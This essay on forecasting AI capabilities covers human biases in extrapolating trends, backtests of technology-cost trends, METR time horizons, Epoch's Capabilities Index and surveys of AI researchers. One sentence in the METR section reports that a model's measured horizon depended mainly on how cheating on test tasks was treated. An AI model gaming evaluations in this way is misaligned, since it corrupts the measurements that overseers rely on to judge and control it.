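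Those studies mostly support the original finding. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, some by pointing and some by naming a number. The participants extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered around the curve. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* found a similar error in how people judged the recent past. Its participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

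*Children's intuitive mathematics* (2007), however, tested 160 children and adults and found that adults' and 13-year-olds' estimates of exponential growth agreed with the correct values. Even many seven-year-olds could tell exponential growth from linear growth. Underestimating exponential growth is common but not inevitable, and the size of the error depends heavily on the task.

### Trend damping

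Most business trends are gentler than a series that multiplies by 2.7 every year, and people tend to underestimate these too. In a typical experiment, subjects see a noisy graph of a company's past sales and mark where they expect the next few points to fall. Their forecasts show trend damping, which means they lie below the curve the experimenter used to generate the points when sales are rising, and above it when sales are falling.

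In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) investigated why people predict too little change when they extend a trend. The usual explanation was anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from the latest value or the average of the series and adjust too little for the trend.

The design of the experiments could also have produced the effect. In most of them, each person forecast both rising and falling series. Someone who is unsure how steep a trend is can sensibly move their forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen so far. Because rising and falling trends partly cancel out in that average, the forecasts would look damped even if people had no general tendency to damp trends.

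Alternatively, people might have learned to damp trends from experience outside the laboratory. Populations, tumours and the use of new technologies often grow quickly at first and then slow as they run short of room or resources, which gives an S-shaped curve. People who have seen many such curves would expect a steep trend to flatten.

Harvey and Reimers looked for a case that anchoring could not explain. If people always adjust too little, their forecasts for a gently rising series may fall only slightly short but should never overshoot. The other two explanations predict that forecasts for an unusually shallow series will be too high, an error Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping.

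In the first experiment, run online, each subject saw 20 graphs, each showing 50 past sales figures, and predicted the next eight figures on each. After every graph they learned how accurate their forecasts were. Harvey and Reimers analysed the forecasts of 662 people and found damping for most of the steeper curves and anti-damping for the shallowest ones. Both effects were stronger when the points were noisier. Two groups also saw the same two curves mixed with different sets of other curves. Subjects made higher forecasts for the same curve if the others they had seen were steeper.

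A second experiment used straight lines and paid participants, with bonuses for accuracy, in case the first group had not looked closely enough. The results from 243 people were much the same. Overshooting on shallow series is evidence against anchoring, at least as a complete explanation, but Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, still describe damping as too small an adjustment from the average of recent values.

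Because neighbouring curves affected people's forecasts, the mixture of series could still have explained all the results. The third experiment therefore gave each person a single graph, so that there were no earlier trends to average. Both damping and, to a lesser degree, anti-damping still appeared. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people arrive with an idea of how fast things normally grow, and that they damp steeper trends and exaggerate shallower ones. This result is noisier than the others because each person made only one set of forecasts and the analysis excluded about a quarter of the participants for extreme answers.

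Research outside psychology supports the idea that damping is sensible. Gardner and McKenzie tested it in 1985 on 1,001 real series from a forecasting competition. A statistical method that gradually flattened the trend was more accurate at longer range than a version that extended it in full. A later competition with 3,003 series gave the same result. Damping also helped more when the data were noisy, which is when people damp more.

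This shows that some damping is a good habit, but not that people damp by the right amount. Harvey and Reimers's explanation is also hard to refute as it stands, because they infer what people regard as normal growth from the slope at which damping turns into anti-damping, and that slope comes from the same forecasts they want to explain. A stronger test would be to measure the trends a group of people meets in daily life first, and then predict the slope at which their forecasts will switch from damping to anti-damping.

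Their account implies that people will usually forecast too low for a quantity that grows as fast as some AI measures, if the trend continues. Wang and Du (2016), in *Effect of psychological distance on trend damping in judgmental forecasting*, found stronger damping for faster-moving series and for forecasts about a more distant future. They also found, as earlier studies had, that people damped falling series more than rising ones. This might matter for AI prices and error rates, which fall as the technology improves.

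### When people extend a trend too far

The economist Werner De Bondt reported in 1993 that lay people make the opposite error with share prices and extend trends too far. Past movements in share prices are of very little use in predicting future ones, so someone who expects a recent rise to continue at the same pace will on average predict too much change.

People make a related mistake with series that have no trend. If the latest value is unusually high, the best forecast often lies part of the way back towards the average. Harvey and Reimers note that people's forecasts tend to stay too close to the latest value, as if an accidental high would last.

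These findings fit with damping if people have a rough idea of normal growth and move every forecast towards it. They would then underestimate a series that grows very fast and overestimate one that is slowing down or flat. This explanation is only a conjecture for share prices, because investors may have other reasons to expect a boom to continue, such as stories about the companies. Still, it is a reason not to treat every forecast error as a failure to imagine enough change, since a person who underestimates a series while it is doubling may overestimate it after it levels off.

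In a survey by the economists Levy and Tasoff, about 15% of people gave estimates of exponential growth that were either below a straight-line projection or above the correct value. So even when the average estimate is too low, some people may have guessed too high.

### What reduces the error

Paying people to be accurate has had little effect. Prizes made Christandl and Fetchenhauer's subjects spend more time on their answers without making them more accurate, and in a later study, raising the maximum reward from $15 to $75 did not improve accuracy. Subjects allowed to use calculators also did no better than subjects forbidden to use them, perhaps because a calculator can't correct the mistake of adding instead of multiplying.

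People judge exponential growth better when it is presented as a falling quantity. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a shrinking area of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each. The typical student took between 54% and 65% of the exponent into account, compared with about 20% for rising series, and the best quarter gave correct answers. A falling series has already covered most of the distance to zero, which leaves less room for a large error. The benefit was smaller with curves. Another 27 students compared pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. One curve moved slowly at first and then faster, while the other moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as a falling exponential series does. The students expected the second curve to get there first 67% of the time.

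Showing people fewer data points also raises their forecasts, but apparently not by helping them account for the growth rate. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), presented the same growth to 128 students as three, five or seven numbers. Forecasts from three numbers were about three times as high as those from seven. The share of the exponent that students used stayed near zero in every case, so the larger jumps between numbers seem only to have made them more willing to give a high forecast. They would probably have been just as willing if the growth had been slower.

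The most popular remedy is a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people extend straight lines well. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic by showing 122 people 20 graphs each. On ordinary scales, they badly underestimated the spread of the disease, most of all when the epidemic was described as more advanced. Their predictions on logarithmic scales were much more accurate. The scatterplot experiment by Ciccione and colleagues also found that the scale made a difference.

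According to *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, both linear and logarithmic scales can mislead people when they do not suit the context, and earlier research had produced conflicting results. A logarithmic scale makes the rate of growth easy to see but obscures the size of an increase, because a rise from 10 to 100 cases looks the same as one from 100,000 to a million. Its advantage in these experiments also depends on growth continuing. If the trend is about to slow, a straight line could encourage people to extend it too far.

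The way data are displayed also affects forecasts. ScienceAlert reports an experiment in which more than 4,000 people forecast an imaginary company's sales. They made lower forecasts from bar charts than from other displays of the same figures. People who forecast COVID-19 cases were more accurate with tables than with line graphs, although the graphs made them more confident.

Growth can also be stated as a doubling time. "Up 26% a day" and "doubling every three days" describe the same epidemic, but the second lets people count doublings instead of compounding a percentage. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that doubling times reduced the underestimation but did not correct a second error, about how many cases a slower spread would prevent. Subjects estimated the cases under fast and slow growth, and separately the number that slowing the spread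 would avoid, which should equal the difference between the first two estimates. Among those who answered the question about avoided cases first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave a lower number than their own estimates implied.

Practice helps if feedback comes quickly. In one experiment, subjects became very accurate after predicting the next value of a single series 100 times and seeing the correct answer each time. When they had to predict two values before getting feedback, their average errors were still small but about ten times as large. Forecasters of AI progress, by contrast, may wait a year for an answer, and by then the next question may concern a different benchmark.

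### From invented series to AI

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people extend trends in AI progress, for instance by showing different groups the same time horizons on ordinary and logarithmic scales. Applying the laboratory results to AI forecasts therefore involves some guesswork, especially when the forecasters are experts.

Training reduces the tendency to underestimate exponential growth but does not eliminate it. Teichman and Zamir report that advanced students of economics and business still showed it, though less than other students did. Familiarity with the subject may also help. Israelis, who had lived through very high inflation, estimated compounding price rises better than Canadians did. AI researchers who look at logarithmic charts every week may have a similar advantage, but nobody has shown that it improves their forecasts.

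The more serious difference is that experts know why a quantity has been growing. A laboratory subject sees 50 dots and perhaps the word "sales", while an AI researcher may know that a developer has ordered ten times as many chips, or that the next model will exhaust a source of training data. Either fact could justify a forecast well away from the past trend, so a gap between the forecast and a formula's result would not by itself show that the expert had made an error.

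The experiments suggest a way to distinguish a mistake in arithmetic from a considered judgement. Suppose that an AI system's time horizon is two hours and has been doubling every six months. If that trend continues, the horizon will double ten times in five years and reach 2,048 hours. An expert who predicts 100 hours should also say how long she expects each doubling to take. If she says six months, her two forecasts contradict each other, and she has probably made the same error as the 1975 subjects. If she says ten or eleven months, her forecasts are consistent, and she has deliberately predicted slower growth.

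## Tests of whether technical trends continue

An expert who deliberately predicts slower growth may well be right. To judge such a forecast, we need to know how often technical trends have continued and how far off people would have been if they had extended them. Researchers have measured both for the cost of ordinary technologies. The record for AI is much shorter, but it allows a few checks.

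### The costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested the trend forecast on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, milk and DNA sequencing. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The results therefore cover only technologies that improved overall, which probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are.

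In the model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative when costs fall) and n_t is the shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels by 20% this year, the expected price in every later year rises by 20% too. A straight line fitted to the whole record would instead imply a quick return to the old path. The forecaster should therefore start from the latest value, as the trend forecast does. Farmer and Lafond used that forecast in its logarithmic form and worked out how large its errors should be. If it uses the last m yearly changes to look τ years ahead, and yearly shocks have a typical size K, the expected squared error, measured in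 units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate between now and the target date, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate of change. The τ²/m comes from estimating that rate from a limited record, since a slightly wrong slope leads further astray every year. The factor in front allows for having to estimate K as well. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

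| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.1 K |
| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.8 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 4.3 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 7.2 K |

For solar panels, K was about 0.15, so a typical ten-year forecast would miss by a factor of 3.2 with the short record and 1.9 with the longer one.

Farmer and Lafond backtested the rule from every possible starting year, using only the six most recent costs at that point, and compared its forecasts with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew over time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for these runs brought the predicted errors close to the real ones, partly because Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to fit those errors.

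They found no significant tendency for costs to fall faster or slower than the trend in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though there is little data at that range. This agrees with the business forecasting competitions, in which some damping of the trend improved longer-range forecasts. These results don't support habitually expecting trends to stop within a few years.

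Two other findings bear on AI. Forecasts based on longer records were better, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. This is a reason not to trust only the last year or two of a trend. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable.

Wright's law, an alternative to the time-based trend, holds that costs fall as the total number of units ever made increases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of the two rules and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Agreement between the two rules therefore gives a forecaster little extra evidence.

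### Solar power and clock speed

Solar panels are a well-known case of experts underestimating a trend. The price of a watt of capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. From 1980 to 2013, it fell by about 10% a year. For many years, the International Energy Agency's main projections showed yearly installations levelling off or growing slowly, but they kept rising. The agency describes these projections as scenarios that assume certain government policies, but many readers used them as forecasts. Using prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond calculated a probability of only about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

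Official forecasts can err just as persistently toward optimism. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs each second, is an example of a trend that stopped. Intel's Pentium ran at 60 megahertz in 1993, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling about every two years. Another ten years at that rate would have brought clock speeds to about 120 gigahertz, but desktop processors in 2014 ran at around 4 gigahertz. The trend stopped because smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power, so faster chips would have overheated.

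The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. A 2004 forecast of "faster computers" could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on which quantity the forecaster named. Sceptics about clock speed also had a better argument than most sceptics about solar power, because they could point to a specific physical limit and engineers could measure how close their chips were to it.

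### How METR fits its trend

The most widely used trend in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025. The method has four steps:

- Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes an average of the times of those who succeed.
- AI models attempt the same tasks several times. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the original study ran each model about eight times on each task.
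- For each model, METR fits a curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.
- METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The published doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that this exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It also fitted better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a specific date.

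A good fit to past data is no proof of a good forecast, so the trend needs a test on later models.

### Testing the trend forward

When METR published its paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours.

| Forecast from February 2025 | Value for February 2026 | Measured value higher by a factor of |
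|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 12 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| Doubling every four months | 7.2 hours | 1.7 |

The published trend was far better than the no-change forecast but still much too low. The third line uses a faster rate that METR mentioned in 2025 as a possibility, based on only six models. That rate would have given the best forecast of the three, so here the longer record gave a worse forecast than the shorter one, contrary to Farmer and Lafond's general finding.

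A miss by a factor of 3.8 is within the normal range for something that changes this fast, so it need not mean that the trend has failed. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating how fast a technology improves to how noisy its progress is. If either curve also applies to AI, a one-year forecast from a six-year record should typically miss by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.8. The comparison is rough, because time horizons are not costs and they grow faster than anything in the 2015 data. Still, it suggests that forecasts extending METR's line should include wide margins of error.

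METR's later revisions also affect the result. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the 207-day trend predicted a time horizon of 104 minutes. METR first measured 137 minutes, then raised the figure to 214 after METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1, depending on which measurement is used. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had first been estimated at about 14.5 hours. The no-change forecast does poorly with or without these revisions, but they are large enough to affect a comparison between two trend forecasts.

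The test suite also has too few tasks that are difficult for the newest models. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons. The June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. The forward test is therefore strongest up to February 2026 and provides little evidence about later months.

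The period an analyst chooses matters as much as the revisions. Using METR's results file, Poleg gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. In January 2026, METR gave a figure of 89 days for the period since 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, these rates lead to 46, 85 and 206 hours a year later. Each of these results could be described as continuing the trend, and all of them exceed what the suite could measure in May.

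Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend fitted to those years may overstate how fast they were improving. The easy range cannot explain the growth from one hour to twelve, which was all above it.

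Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. The data therefore cannot show, on this view, whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". This is a fair warning about such phrases, but a forecast of METR's number can still be right or wrong, whatever the number means.

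METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when success requires judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

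### Schrittwieser's dated forecasts

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend in a blog post in September 2025. He predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and models to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

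The best model he could have started from was GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 137 minutes. With no change, the horizon would still have been 2.3 hours in mid-2026, and on the 207-day trend it would have reached 6.8 hours. His forecast of eight hours was therefore slightly above the published trend. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours more than four months early, so even a forecast that many people would have considered bold predicted too little change.

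That verdict depends on a 50% success rate, which was not part of the prediction. At an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about one hour, and Claude Mythos Preview about four. An employer who expected a reliable day's work would say the forecast had failed.

The other two predictions are harder to check because "many industries" and "frequently" have no fixed meaning. For expert performance, Schrittwieser relied on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of real work products. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe it as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They report that professionals judged the best 2025 model's work at least as good as a human expert's in just under half of cases. A clear threshold on GDPval would have made his second prediction testable.

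### Why an early S-curve hides its ceiling

Far below its ceiling, the logistic curve, a common form of S-curve, is almost exactly exponential. Suppose that a time horizon is one hour today and has been doubling every six months. Here is endless doubling beside three logistic curves that began with the same doubling time and also reach one hour today:

| | 2 years ago | 1 year ago | In 2 years | In 5 years |
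|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless doubling | 3.75 min | 15.0 min | 16 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Ceiling of 1,000 hours | 3.75 min | 15.0 min | 15.8 hours | 506 hours |
| Ceiling of 100 hours | 3.79 min | 15.1 min | 13.9 hours | 91 hours |
| Ceiling of 20 hours | 3.93 min | 15.6 min | 9.1 hours | 19.6 hours |

The past values differ by at most 5%, but the five-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than 50. Real measurements are much too imprecise to detect a 5% difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Such data can't distinguish a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 1,000 hours, or from no ceiling.

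The algebra shows why. A logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint t₀ is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is close to L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling L and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time, ln 2 / k, leaves this expression unchanged. Early data therefore determine a combination of the ceiling and the midpoint, but not either one separately.

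METR calls the logistic curve a poor fit to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that small differences in the early data could lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is better, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits the data as well as an exponential does, and the fit doesn't show where that ceiling is.

Exponential and S-shaped curves look alike early on, and both sides of the argument about AI can misuse this. "All exponentials end" is true of physical quantities, but it doesn't tell us when growth will stop. We would also see "no sign of slowing" in the early part of either curve. Forecasts a year or two ahead are less affected, because the curves stay close together until a few doublings before the ceiling. Any argument for a nearby ceiling has to be based on what drives the growth, as it was for clock speed.

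### Reasons to expect a slowdown

AI developers have improved their models partly by spending much more on them. Spending on chips can't keep multiplying forever, power stations and data centres take years to build, and people have written only a limited amount of useful text. Any of these limits could slow progress even if researchers kept having good ideas.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. Recent models owe much of their improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and adjusts according to its results. Developers could increase this training very quickly because it started as a tiny part of the total cost. Once it costs as much as the rest of the training, another tenfold increase makes the total bill much larger. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning yields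 less improvement per unit of computing than earlier methods did.

The growth of OpenAI's largest training runs has already paused once. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large run. GPT-5, released six months later, used less training compute by Epoch AI's estimate, because OpenAI put more of its effort into training after the initial phase. METR's time horizons still grew from one hour to twelve over the following year, whereas a forecast that treated bigger runs as the only source of progress would have predicted a slowdown. This doesn't refute Ord, who argues that gains from the later phase of training will also run out, but it shows that a limit on one input does not by itself imply a limit on progress.

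Public data are too sparse to settle the matter statistically. Costa found that only seven of 62 AI systems had both a METR time horizon and a known or estimated amount of training compute. None of the closed models in his sample from 2026 had a compute estimate.

METR had access to much better data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion either.

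A different objection is that the benchmark trends are real but may not be relevant. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks had been flat. Newer figures no longer support that claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, so October's agents did better on these tasks than March's agents had on tasks half as long.

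Naam revised his case in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the 80% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes within OpenAI and 9 minutes within Google. Projections from benchmark results were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

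These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, since agents can succeed more often on long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach 80%. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's caution that staff may have given agents a different mix of work as the models improved. If people hand over harder tasks each month, the success rate will understate progress. The data also cover only five months at one company. Naam's evidence gives little reason to expect METR's trend to change, though it is a good reason not to use that trend to forecast everyday reliability.

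### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, is a broader measure for checking whether progress has slowed without relying on METR's tasks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so harder benchmarks can replace older ones as those become saturated. Its units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores matter.

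On this index, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

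We can test this series in the same way as METR's. As of August 2025, a straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rose 10 points a year and gave 161 for September 2026. The no-change forecast was 150. Astra scored 167, above both. Epoch's faster rate of 15 points a year gives 166, but this isn't a fair backtest because the rate is partly based on models released after GPT-5. The index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, despite the pause in OpenAI's training runs, but this doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2027.

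The index can also be used to check METR's trend. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. iXBT reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, puts its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, or a doubling every 3.7 months by the same rule. This check is only partly independent, because the same kinds of easily marked tasks make up most of both measures, and Naam's objection applies to both.

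Some evidence points to acceleration. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and noted that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone do not clearly show a change of pace, and that the evidence for acceleration depends on models Anthropic had not released. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of computing power is not yet holding researchers back, but thinks it still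 could later.

### A forecast that mixes three possibilities

Overall, the evidence favours the trend as a central forecast for the next year or two. The trend is a much weaker guide five or ten years ahead, when a ceiling that nobody can see today could matter. A single trend line with a narrow range of uncertainty would also ignore good arguments for both a slowdown and a speed-up. A forecaster can account for these by making separate forecasts for continuation, slowdown and speed-up, weighting each by its probability, and adding them together.

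One such question is "What will be the highest score of a publicly released model on Epoch's Capabilities Index in September 2027?" The forecast starts from Astra's score of 167 and considers three scenarios: progress continues at 14 points a year, slows to half that rate, or speeds up to double it. The weights are a judgement. Continuation gets half because the index has risen at roughly the same pace for two years, and the other two scenarios get a quarter each because neither has clearly stronger support.

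| Scenario | Probability | Rise in one year | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 50% | 14 | 181 |
| Slows | 25% | 7 | 174 |
| Speeds up | 25% | 28 | 195 |

Each central forecast needs some spread of its own. Here we assume a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. To find the probability that the score will exceed 190, we calculate it for each scenario and take the weighted sum. It is about 0.1% if progress continues, practically zero if it slows, and 95% if it speeds up, so

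0.50 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24

The mixture has a median of 181, the same as the trend forecast, but it spreads scores more widely. Its 80% range is 173 to 196, while the trend alone would give about 177 to 185.

The forecaster who used only the trend gave a score above 190 a probability of 0.1%. If the score does exceed 190, this forecaster gets a log score of −6.6, against −1.4 for the mixture. If it stays below 190, the trend-only forecaster scores almost 0 and the mixture scores −0.27. The mixture does better on average if the true chance of passing 190 is more than about 5%.

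The scenarios' probabilities should change as results arrive. In March 2027, the best model would score about 174 if the trend continues, 170.5 if it slows and 181 if it speeds up. If it actually scores 177, we multiply each scenario's prior probability by how likely that score was under the scenario, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%. With the same spread of 3 points, "continues" rises from 50% to about 71%, "speeds up" falls from 25% to 24%, and "slows" falls from 25% to 6%. A forecaster who still expected a slowdown would then need a reason to think it would begin in the following six months.

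## Surveys of AI researchers, other experts and the public

A trend line uses only past data, but AI researchers may know things that the data do not yet reflect. Several groups have therefore asked them when they expect certain advances. The answers show what respondents believed at the time, including opinions they formed only when asked. Respondents usually gain nothing by being right. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the longest series of such surveys, mentions in its *FAQ* that it sent $50 to each of about 2,000 people to encourage replies. The payment did not depend on accuracy.

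### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without a major disruption. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

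| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | Years away | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results of the last wave, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

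The expected date and the expected wait are easy to confuse. *2022 AI expert survey results*, the project's first report on the 2022 wave, reported that the wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016. But six of those years had simply passed, and the date had moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. (The journal article later gave 2060.) The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023, but authors from the new venues held similar views to the others, so this does not explain the jump.

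The all-tasks date has moved earlier in every wave. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise at once. A long run of moves in one direction would therefore suggest that people had been reacting too slowly. But three moves are too few to support that conclusion, and the all-occupations date moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. Researchers have changed their minds, but we can't yet tell whether the old dates were wrong, because nobody has built the machines in question.

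### Two wordings and two dates

The all-occupations question is about almost the same event. Respondents estimated when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people, again leaving adoption aside. If machines could do every task better, it is hard to see which occupation would remain. Yet in 2023, the 774 people who answered this question gave a 50% date 69 years later than the 1,714 who answered the question about tasks.

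Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But the question told respondents to ignore adoption, although some may have overlooked the instruction. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The order of the questions may be the cause. People who got the occupations version started by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a later date than someone who has pictured "tasks" in general.

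A second difference in wording had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Anchoring may be part of the reason, since respondents who see 50 years offered as an ordinary option may take it as a hint about the sensible range.

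Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for instance, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median of these extrapolations was 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about all tasks and 93 for the one about all occupations. Most respondents (60%) also thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% thought it had been slower.

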